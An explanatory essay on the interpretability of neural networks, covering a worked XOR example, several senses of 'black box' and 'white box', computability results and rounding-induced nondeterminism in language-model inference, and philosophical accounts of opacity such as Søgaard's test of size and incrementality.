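# Computable but not understandable: white-box and black-box interpretability of neural networks

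## What does a neural network do, and what do "black box" and "white box" mean?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a simple cut-off, many times over. The inputs may represent the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question or the entries on a loan application, and the outputs may represent the label "cat", the next word or the chance of default. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a network produces its outputs.

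Anyone who has a trained network's numbers can rerun it and check each multiplication, but the engineers who built it often cannot say why it scored one applicant as a bad risk and the next as a good one. Some researchers look for an explanation by treating the network as a black box and studying only its inputs and outputs, while others treat it as a white box and study the numbers inside. Both terms have several meanings, which are easier to distinguish after seeing the network's arithmetic.

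### Units, weights and layers

The building block of a network is the unit. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set it out, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The unit then applies a non-linear function to z. The result is its activation, the value the unit takes on that input. Perhaps the most common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. With weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, and ReLU leaves it at 0.87. If the bias were −0.5 instead, the sum would be −0.13 and the activation would be 0.

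Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the whole network as nested functions, f(x) = fn(… f2(f1(x))), where each function is a layer and n is the depth. All layers before the last are called "hidden", which is a little misleading because anyone running the network can print their values. Without the cut-off, a hundred layers would reduce algebraically to a single weighted sum.

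The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training sets their values. A training program feeds in examples with known answers, measures how far the outputs are from those answers, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The list of these effects is the gradient, and the procedure for calculating it is backpropagation. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process. After training, running the network is just calculation with fixed parameters.

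### A network small enough to read

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 exactly when they differ. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To output 0 on (0, 0), b must be zero or less. To output 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), both w1 + b and w2 + b must be above zero. Their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is then above zero too, so w1 + w2 + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero. The unit therefore outputs 1 on (1, 1), where XOR requires 0.

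Three units in two layers are enough. The solution below comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, and Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce it for their students:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
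| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network has nine parameters, two of which are biases of zero, and a reader can say what every part is for. The unit h1 counts the ones. The unit h2 stays at 0 until both inputs are 1. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are 1. A reader who knows this can predict the output without redoing the sums. The description can be extended to any pair of numbers. If s is x1 + x2, the output is 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is greater than 1.

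The tidy network is much easier to understand because a person picked its weights. Take h1 = ReLU(0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2), h2 = ReLU(3·x1 + 3·x2 − 3) and output = 2.5·h1 − (2/3)·h2. This version gives the same output as the tidy one for every possible input, but even with so few weights, it takes a minute with a pencil to work that out. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even for simpler functions such as AND and OR, infinitely many settings of the weights work. Training reduces the error, but it has no general tendency to reach the setting that a reader would find easiest to understand.

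The designer of the XOR network also knew the function in advance. According to the textbook chapter *Breaking Through*, in 1969 someone who knew the target function could build a multi-layer network for it by hand, but no broadly effective algorithm existed for training one. Nobody can write down the target function for recognising a cat. We have only labelled photographs, and training finds weights that fit them. There is no plan to consult, because nobody decided what any particular unit would be for.

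Size is another obstacle to understanding a network. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its language model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was at that point the largest model with downloadable weights, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The French company Mistral followed in October with a one-trillion-parameter model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Reading Kimi K3's parameters at one per second, without sleep, would take almost 89,000 years, and the reader would still have no explanation like "h1 counts the ones".

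### Three meanings of "black box"

The phrase "black box" comes from electronic engineering. An engineer has a sealed box with terminals on the outside, applies voltages to some of them, measures the others, and has to work out what is inside, or at least whether the box still works. In the 1950s and 1960s, cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, adopted the idea. In *Building the Black Box*, the historian Petrick traces it into a range of scientific work, including digital representations of the human brain, and on to "white boxes" that might replicate a black box.

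The casing kept that engineer from seeing inside the box. Someone who has downloaded a neural network's weights can look at everything inside it, but people still call it a black box. They now use the phrase in three different ways.

"Black box" sometimes describes a model that nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend" and says deep networks are usually of this kind. A plainer word is "opaque", meaning that a given group of people cannot understand why the model produces its outputs, even if they can see all its parts. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of opacity. In this sense, a "white box" is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, that a person can read and follow directly.

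"Black box" can also describe a way of studying a model. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, even if the model's insides are readable. For example, feeding the four binary inputs to the XOR network and noting the answers is a black-box test of a perfectly readable model. Even on a network this small, such a test has limits. Another network gives the same four answers by subtracting one input from the other, where the original adds them: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), output = h1 + h2. A tester who tries only zeros and ones cannot tell the two apart. The tester would have to think of trying an input such as (0.5, 0.5), for which the original outputs 1 and the subtracting network outputs 0.

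A white-box method uses a model's internals, such as its parameters, gradients or activations. Engineers call access to these internals "white-box access". Having white-box access to Kimi K3 means having 2.8 trillion numbers, but it does not make Kimi K3 a white box in the sense of an interpretable model. Mixing up these two senses of "white box" causes a good deal of confusion.

The third use is about ownership. If a company keeps a model secret, outsiders call it a black box however simple it is, and "white box" would mean that the owner has published it. Rudin's standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary program widely used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Whether a defendant can examine the program despite the owner's trade secrets is a legal matter.

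Technical definitions of "black box" often combine secrecy and opacity. For example, *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) counts a model as a black box if its internals are unknown to the observer, or if they are known but humans cannot understand them. These problems need different remedies, since publishing a model's internals ends the secrecy but does not make them any easier to understand.

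In an appendix, Rudin distinguishes models that are complicated but public from models that are simple but secret. People at least know which variables a public model uses and what form it has, and can try to analyse it piece by piece, whereas they may not even be able to query a secret one. Rudin adds that owners who want to keep a model secret so they can go on selling it have a reason to make it complicated, because a very short formula is easy to reconstruct from its outputs.

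| System | Can outsiders inspect it? | Could a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with published weights (Kimi K3) | Yes | No |
| Points table that its owner keeps secret | No | Yes |
| Points table that its owner publishes (SCHUFA's new score) | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with unpublished weights | No | No |

Rudin reproduces a points table with only five lines for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. A person collects points for prior arrests and for being aged 18 to 24, and loses one for being 40 or older. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 to 50.0% and a total of 4 to 95.3%. A machine-learning algorithm chose the lines and the points, but a clerk could apply them. Keeping the table secret would stop people from seeing it, but would not make it harder to understand.

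COMPAS may be a real example of a model that is proprietary but not complicated. Rudin cites evidence for this, but she also complains in the same paper that computing a score takes more than 130 factors and invites typing errors, which is slightly at odds with that evidence.

A German credit score has moved from one row of the table to another. Under the old score of SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, people could learn roughly what method produced their number, such as logistic regression, but not which items counted or how much weight each carried (Blasek, 2025). Logistic regression is in effect a single unit with a smoother function in place of ReLU. If that was the method, SCHUFA withheld a weighted sum of about 250 data points, by PwC Legal's count.

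SCHUFA's new score, introduced in March 2026, runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA describes it as the total of the points for twelve criteria. PwC Legal reports that a consumer with no payment defaults on record gets 264 points for that criterion, while one who has only just settled a default gets 100. SCHUFA says that people can work out their own score without statistical expertise. But in September 2026, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) relayed an investigation which found that SCHUFA also uses scores that consumers do not see. According to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026), one of these is a separate score for mortgages, and some of the additional models are more complex than the public one.

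Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases of language models and found that none included the recipe for its training data. Someone who downloads one of these published models can inspect every parameter but cannot retrace how training produced it. The strongest models usually have unpublished weights. In the ranking that the report reproduces for 1 September 2026, the top four models were all closed.

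### Words for explanations

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or give the meaning of something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition does not specify what the explanation covers, where it comes from or whether it is true. Researchers have separate terms for each of these.

A local explanation accounts for one output. For example, the XOR network gave 1 on the input (1, 0) because h1 was 1 and h2 was 0. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, such as that the network counts the ones and subtracts two when both inputs are 1. A local explanation can be much simpler than a global one. Rudin describes loan models made of hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, which would take pages to print, but any single refusal can be explained by just one of those grounds.

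A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. This method often builds a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque one. An interpretable model doesn't require a separate method, because the model itself is the explanation.

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually computes its output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Suppose someone says that the XOR network outputs 1 because it checks whether its inputs differ. This explanation predicts the output correctly for all inputs of zeros and ones, but it is unfaithful because the network adds its inputs and never takes their difference. The same explanation would be faithful for the subtracting network.

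Rudin gives a higher-stakes example, models that predict rearrest. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the American data, an imitation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. Telling a defendant that "the model predicts your arrest because you are black" would fairly summarize the pattern in the outputs, but it would be false as an account of how the model calculated them.

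Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. This holds for imitations of a whole model, but an explanation of a single output can be entirely faithful without being able to replace the model, as with the statement about h1 and h2 above.

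## In what sense is a trained network computable, and what does that guarantee?

A function is computable if a machine can get the output from the input by following a step-by-step procedure. Alan Turing made this precise in 1936 by describing an imaginary machine. It has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules, such as "if the square holds a 1 and the machine is in state 3, write 0, move left and switch to state 5". By Turing's definition, a function is computable if some machine of this kind turns every input into the right output and then stops. Turing modelled the machine on a clerk with pencil and paper. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, any calculation that a clerk or a digital computer can do by following fixed rules can also be done by a Turing machine. The machine has unlimited tape and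 time, so a computable function may still take far too long to compute in practice.

A trained network meets this definition. Its parameters are fixed, and a computer typically stores each one in 16 or 32 bits. Running the network means multiplying, adding and comparing such numbers, with a fixed rule for rounding each result. The number of layers and units fixes the number of operations in advance, so the calculation always ends. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) states the result for idealized networks that work with real numbers, whose digits may never end. If the activation function is computable, as ReLU is, so is the network, because it only chains computable steps.

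A language model repeats this calculation for each token, or word-piece, that it adds to the text. Many services pick the next token by a weighted random draw, but a program generates the "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who logs the seed can repeat the draw.

Suppose a clerk computed the output of a model with 70 billion parameters by hand. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires about 140 billion operations. At one operation a second, without breaks, the first token would take more than 4,400 years, and an answer of 400 tokens would take about 1.8 million.

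The clerk would end up with an answer, a full record of the calculation and a procedure for repeating it. At fifty lines a page, the record for one token would fill 2.8 billion pages and contain no explanation of what any unit is for. It would also be little help in predicting how the model responds to a new prompt. Unlike a reader who understands the small XOR network, the clerk would need another 4,400 years of work to find out.

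Turing's definition does not require such a shortcut. A lender could roll a die for each of a million possible loan applications and write the results in a table. The table defines a computable function because a program can look up any entry, but there is no reason behind any of the entries. Trained networks, however, often do well on inputs that were not in their training data, so they must have picked up some regularities. Knowing that a network is computable is not enough to identify those regularities, and how hard they are to find is a question for complexity theory.

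### Repeating a run exactly

Anyone can in principle repeat a computable procedure and get the same result. But sending the same prompt to the same language model twice can produce different answers, even when random sampling is turned off and the program always picks the highest-scoring token.

The cause is rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds to 1, and then adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. Both results are correct under the format's rules, and they differ because the additions happened in a different order.

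Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the order of additions partly by the size of the batch. When the load on the server changes, the batch size changes, and so does the rounding. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues, in a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), that this is the main reason answers vary. Many people had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

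*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the effect on a small model over 32,640 prediction steps. When the researchers ran each text alone twice, the top token never changed. When they ran each text in a batch of 32, it changed at 320 steps in bfloat16, at 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and at none with 32-bit numbers. The bfloat16 changes affected only about 1% of steps, but each token influences the ones after it. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two conditions before the researchers applied their remedy.

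These differences can affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition maths problems under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

Researchers disagree about whether a run can be repeated exactly. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing companies that run language models, treats exact repetition as infeasible and checks only that a run stays within a numerical tolerance. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a "tractable engineering problem" and cites Thinking Machines Lab, which got bit-identical outputs in 1,000 runs by fixing the order of additions. This reduced throughput by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and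 Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller reduction of 34.35%.

Making outputs repeatable is harder than one would expect from those figures. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, that are meant to do this. Most configurations passed every test with one model, but with another, all four failed some comparisons in every category, including when the server split a prompt into chunks of a different size. The team then built its own engine, with a computer-checked proof that the same prompt and starting state give the same scores to the last bit. The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, although it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

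"Infeasible" is therefore too strong, at least for an operator who controls the whole system. The Vosti guarantee holds for one fixed configuration of model, software and hardware, so reproducing a decision years later requires a record of all three. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three different processor designs, but only for the linear layers, which compute weighted sums. Qin and colleagues also point out that repeatable results aren't necessarily correct. An engine could produce the same wrong scores every time and still satisfy their definition.

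### Two ways a task can fail to be computable

Everything so far concerns running an existing network. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) ask whether any algorithm could solve the network's task with a guarantee that the answer is right. They use this to test whether digital computers can meet legal demands such as transparency. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) give the full mathematics in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*.

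Neural networks' tasks involve real numbers, which a computer cannot always store exactly, but it can work with a procedure that produces better and better approximations. Formally, a representation of a number x is a computable sequence of fractions r1, r2, r3, … such that |rk − x| ≤ 2^(−k) for every k. A real function f is computable if one Turing machine can turn any representation of x into a representation of f(x). The user chooses a margin of error, and the machine determines how precise the input must be and returns an answer within that margin.

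A computable function in this sense must be continuous, meaning it has no jumps. The machine reads only finitely many approximations to x before it produces each part of its output, and other inputs very close to x would have fitted those approximations equally well.

A classifier's output jumps from one class to another. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of 600 or more, and scores can be any real number. If an applicant's score is exactly 600, the program may receive the approximations 599.9, 599.99, 599.999 and so on. It can never rule out a true score slightly below 600, so it must either wait forever or answer without a guarantee. Boche and his co-authors call this a Type 1 failure, meaning that no algorithm solves the task correctly for every input. They prove that it occurs whenever two classes come arbitrarily close to each other. If no applicant could score between 590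 and 610, an approximation accurate to within 5 points would be enough to classify every applicant correctly.

The 2025 paper also shows that, in general, no algorithm can reliably flag when the program's answer is wrong. For instance, nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will call for human help in every case where computability limits its performance. But the range of doubtful cases can be tiny. The lender's program could approve scores clearly above 600, refuse those clearly below, and send any score within a thousandth of a point of 600 to a person. It would refer a few cases that it could have decided correctly, but that hardly matters.

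In a Type 2 failure, a correct solver exists but no learning algorithm can be relied on to find it from data. According to the theorem on training networks, for any learning algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is some network whose parameters the algorithm cannot recover even approximately, whichever examples of the network's behaviour it receives. The algorithm also cannot find different parameters that produce the same outputs.

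The proof relies on pairs of networks with nearly the same outputs but very different weights. In one such pair, the first network always outputs 0, and the second outputs 0 except for a very low, very steep bump. Training examples from the two are almost identical. A computable learning algorithm is continuous, so it returns almost the same parameters for both. But a steep slope requires large weights, so those parameters must be far off for at least one of the networks.

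Boche and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that the Type 2 failure disappears if the learned network only has to match the training examples to within a chosen margin of error. Their algorithm tries networks with rational parameters one by one until it finds one that fits, which they say is usually impractical. Fitting the training examples well also doesn't ensure good answers on new ones, unless further conditions hold.

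### What rounding repairs

Actual computers avoid much of this trouble through quantization, which replaces real numbers with a limited set of values. If every number has the same fixed number of decimal places, the problem is equivalent to one about whole numbers, which a computer can calculate exactly.

Type 1 failure then cannot occur for any classification task with a bounded range of inputs, because there are only finitely many inputs and a program could list the right answer for each. The lender's die-roll table is computable for the same reason.

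For Type 2 failure, Boche and colleagues prove in the AI Act paper that an algorithm can recover any whole-number network of a given shape exactly from a suitable set of examples. In the proof, this set includes an example whose input encodes all the network's parameters. The proof is valid, but we can learn little about ordinary training from a dataset that already contains the answer. The 2025 paper adds a version that applies to any training data but guarantees correct outputs only on the training examples.

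Quantization also leaves it undecidable whether the rounded task agrees with the original one. If the lender rounds scores to the nearest whole number, the rounded rule approves an applicant with a score of 599.6, while the original rule refuses them. No program can tell for every real-valued score whether the two rules agree, because it would again have to determine which side of 600 the score is on.

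How much this matters depends on where the task's numbers come from. If the lender's scores were already whole numbers, there is nothing to round and so no original rule that rounding could change. The 2025 paper acknowledges that such a task usually carries over directly to a digital computer. The impossibility results therefore apply more strongly to driving or medical imaging, where the inputs come from a continuous physical world, than to a credit file.

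### From computable to transparent

*Mathematical Algorithm Design*, an earlier paper by Boche and colleagues, links computability to transparency. It describes algorithmic transparency as a requirement that the factors behind a decision be visible to lawmakers, operators, users and the people affected. Its technical definition is much narrower and calls an implementation "transparent" if its result depends only on the input, not on how that input is represented. For example, a program must reach the same result whether it receives one half as the sequence 0.5, 0.50, 0.500, ... or as 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999, .... The paper proves that a function has a transparent implementation on a Turing machine exactly when the function is computable.

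The earlier paper applies this test only to reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, as a medical scanner does. For two standard formulations of this problem, no Turing machine can solve every case, so no transparent algorithm exists. Some versions can be solved on an idealized analog machine that handles real numbers exactly, but nobody knows whether such a machine could be built. The later papers extend the negative results to classification and training, and explore quantization as a remedy on ordinary digital hardware.

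The narrow definition does describe a valuable property. If a model's answer changes because other people's requests were processed in the same batch, something other than the input has influenced the decision, and the person affected has good reason to object.

But it has little to do with understanding. Since running a network is computable, the paper's theorems imply that the 70-billion-parameter network has a transparent implementation, even though it takes 2.8 billion pages per token and can give an answer that nobody understands. Anyone can follow the rule "approve a score of 600 or more", but if scores are real numbers, the rule fails the test and lacks the guarantee.

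Boche and colleagues accept the first half of this. They call a transparent implementation a "minimum requirement" and say that the black-box behaviour of deep learning makes further analysis necessary. The second half is a problem for the AI Act paper's inference that transparency and a right to explanation may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware. That inference holds only if the law requires proof that an answer matches the ideal solution to the task. An applicant who asks why the lender's model gave her a score of 580 is asking about the model, which is computable.

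The AI Act paper calls its notion of trustworthiness "rather strict" and says that other notions are easier to put into practice. According to the 2025 paper, it is unclear how far non-computability limits performance in practice, and less strict measures such as statistical testing must suffice where proof is unavailable. The earlier paper remarks that human judgement would probably fail the test as well. It also concedes that the formalism is hard to apply where people must decide on incomplete information and there is no clear right answer, as is usual when a judge sets bail or an employer chooses between applicants.

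## What do people mean when they say a network cannot be understood?

A clerk who spent 4,400 years computing a language model's next token by hand would see every number involved but still could not explain why the model produced that token. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the clerk is missing, largely because they ask different questions. Some ask whether a person could follow the calculation. Others ask what regularities the network has learned, or how training produced its weights.

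### Following every step

Paul Humphreys brought the term "epistemic opacity" into philosophy while writing about computer simulations. In 2004 he described an opaque simulation as one in which most steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). His later definition, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), makes opacity relative to a person. A process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. The same process might not be opaque to a creature with a much longer life and a better memory.

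Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel (2020) doubts this in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Examining a long program this way could take more than a lifetime, and even someone who finished might not know how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks people's time limits can differ by only a few orders of magnitude, because human capacities are so small. Under any of these limits, a person could simulate the XOR network but not a 70-billion-parameter model. This standard doesn't favour any type of model, so a long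 enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A person may still be able to understand the parts of a model that is too big to simulate. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a model "fathomable" if a person can take it in all at once, and "intelligible" if a person can inspect it part by part. SCHUFA's old credit score, for example, may have been a weighted sum of 250 items. Nobody could keep 250 weights in mind, but anyone with the list could look up how much a missed payment lowers the score, and the amount would be the same for every applicant.

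Zerilli places deep networks lower, as merely "tractable", meaning that a machine can compute them exactly. These networks combine many inputs in non-linear ways, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs that might interact, before counting larger groups. Zerilli says that linearity is what keeps a large model intelligible, but his table also lists random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible, which are not linear.

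### Secrecy, skill and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, identifies three obstacles to understanding: companies and states keep systems secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning optimises over a huge number of dimensions in a way that does not match human reasoning. Only the third remains for an engineer who has the weights and can read code.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because their users lack the skills to question them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human could understand them. It puts virtually all systems trained on large datasets in both groups. "In principle" seems too strong. Zerilli also uses the phrase, on the grounds that disentangling the effects of the inputs is "practically impossible", but that is a limit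 of unaided people, which better tools might overcome.

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data used. A person can have any of these without the others. For instance, cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to calculate, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. The rounding differences that arise when a server processes several users' requests together are an example of a lack of run transparency, and nobody could find them by reading the weights.

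On Creel's account, a deep network mainly lacks functional transparency. An engineer can know the training procedure and trace a small network's activations from input to output, and still not know what method the trained network follows. There is no equivalent of a rule such as "count the ones, and subtract two if both inputs are 1".

Lipton also asks whether each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, a property he calls decomposability. He advises caution even when the parts seem to have obvious meanings. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or a weak immune system.

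When scientists say they cannot understand a network, they often mean that they don't know what it has learned about the world. Boge, as summarised by Doboszewski and Elder, calls this w-opacity and separates it from h-opacity, which concerns how a network learns. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep. They keep only about 100 of the 600 million detected each second. Even if a network sorted collisions very well, the physicists might learn nothing about new physics from it, because they would not know what pattern it had found.

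### Søgaard's test

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which property of networks makes them opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts who examine it cannot explain "in general" why its inputs lead to its outputs. He calls it training-opaque when they cannot explain in general how its parameters came from its training data. The two definitions correspond roughly to two ways a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

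To find out which properties make a network opaque, Søgaard starts with a model that people already consider transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is sufficient for opacity. He rejects the reverse method, removing a property from an opaque network to see whether it becomes clear, because several properties may be making it opaque. If a book has a difficult subject and long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

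He starts with small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier treats each clue as separate evidence and sets the clue's weight by counting how often it occurs in each class.

| Property added | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Continuous values in place of discrete symbols | No | No |
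| Nonlinearity | Effects of inputs do not simply add up | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training in small steps, on batches in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the algorithm guarantees the same result in any order |

Søgaard illustrates the problem of size with an imagined naive Bayes model that sorts film reviews. A favourable review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and "these four outweigh those two" is a decent explanation. The explanation grows with the review until nobody can follow it. A decision tree with a million nested questions is just as impossible to follow. But each parameter in the huge naive Bayes model is still a simple count, so size does not make the training opaque.

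Continuity does not explain why a network cannot be understood, because naive Bayes also works with continuous probabilities, and a short rule about people's height and age is clear. Nonlinearity does not explain it either. Søgaard gives a tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. This is XOR with coloured shapes, so no single unit can compute it, but it is easy to understand.

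Søgaard also chains two threshold rules. The first replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30. The second takes the result and, if it is above 15, multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. The outcome is x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for inputs above 30. A long chain of such rules would be hard to follow, but he attributes that difficulty to the chain's length, and so to size.

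Instrumentality is the complaint that hidden units do not stand for anything. Søgaard replies that a hidden unit combines several inputs into one quantity, as physicists combine volume and density into mass. A small decision tree that used mass would not be opaque. If a unit combines too many inputs for anyone to grasp, he again attributes the opacity to size.

Incrementality can make training opaque even with two parameters. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a single unit whose two weights start at zero. Whenever a good borrower scores zero or less, the training program adds that borrower's two numbers to the weights. Ann's numbers are (1, 0) and Ben's are (1, 2), and both repaid their loans. If Ann comes first, the weights become (1, 0), Ben then scores 1, and the weights stay the same. If Ben comes first, the weights become (1, 2), Ann then scores 1, and the weights stay the same.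 A new applicant with the numbers (1, −1) scores 1 under the first set of weights and −1 under the second. Whether she gets the loan therefore depends on the order of the training examples, which the lender may never have recorded.

According to Søgaard, a network's training history has no bearing on its inference-opacity. Training begins from random weights, which could, by extraordinary chance, be identical to those of a fully trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one had never seen any data.

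### Is size really to blame?

One objection is that the five properties might cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard replies that not all deep networks have all five, since some have no nonlinear activation functions and some use only two-valued weights. The networks that matter are all large, instrumental and incremental. Online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that keep updating as data arrive, can also have all three properties, but small ones are transparent. Søgaard has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and proposes, as a "bold empirical hypothesis", that none exist, though he admits he cannot prove that size is the only sufficient source of opacity.

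This reply covers only combinations that leave out size, so it does not rule out that nonlinearity makes a large model much harder to understand than a linear model of the same size. Adding one property at a time to a small model could never reveal such an effect. Søgaard disputes Zerilli's emphasis on linearity, using a rule that labels a prediction "confident" if its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is nonlinear and easy to understand, but it is also tiny. For large models, Zerilli's argument is stronger. A weighted sum of a million items is very long, but each item contributes in the same way for every applicant. In a network with a million ReLUs, we may learn nothing about an input's effect for one applicant from its effect for another.

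Whether size makes a model impossible to understand also depends on the words "in general" in Søgaard's definition. In a balanced decision tree with about a million endpoints, the decision on any one applicant takes only 20 yes-or-no questions. Lipton similarly distinguishes the size of a tree from the length of a path through it. A rejected applicant can read the 20 answers that led to her refusal, so she has a complete local explanation, but an auditor who wants to understand the whole tree has to deal with about a million endpoints. Creel argues that being able to trace a few paths does not make a model transparent.

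Even a global explanation can be short when the network is large. Take the XOR network and feed its output into both inputs of a second copy, then a third, and so on for ten copies. The chain has 90 parameters. An input of 0.31 becomes 0.62, then 0.76, then 0.48, and the tenth copy outputs 0.56. For any input between 0 and 1, the chain's output is the distance between 1,024 times the input and the nearest even number. For 0.31, the product is 317.44, which is 0.56 away from 318. With exact arithmetic, a chain of 100,000 copies would have 900,000 parameters and an equally short description, with a bigger multiplier.

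Trained networks sometimes contain this kind of simplicity. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports many cases in which complex networks learned simple representations, and attributes this to a tendency in training to favour them. Søgaard's argument allows for this. He says that large models are opaque because many problems have no solution with only a few relevant variables, and he proposes summarising a large network with a much smaller one. The number of parameters is therefore only a rough guide to whether a network can be understood. The length of its shortest faithful description matters more, and complexity theorists have ways of measuring how hard such descriptions are to find.

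The chain also raises doubts about the hypothesis that small models are never opaque. If we reduce the network's output weights by 5%, the shortcut with even numbers no longer works, and a reader must again calculate one pass at a time. A single copy that feeds its output back into its inputs has only nine parameters, however many passes it makes. Søgaard would presumably count the passes as size, as he does with long chains of thresholds, but then "size" would mean the amount of computation rather than the number of parameters.

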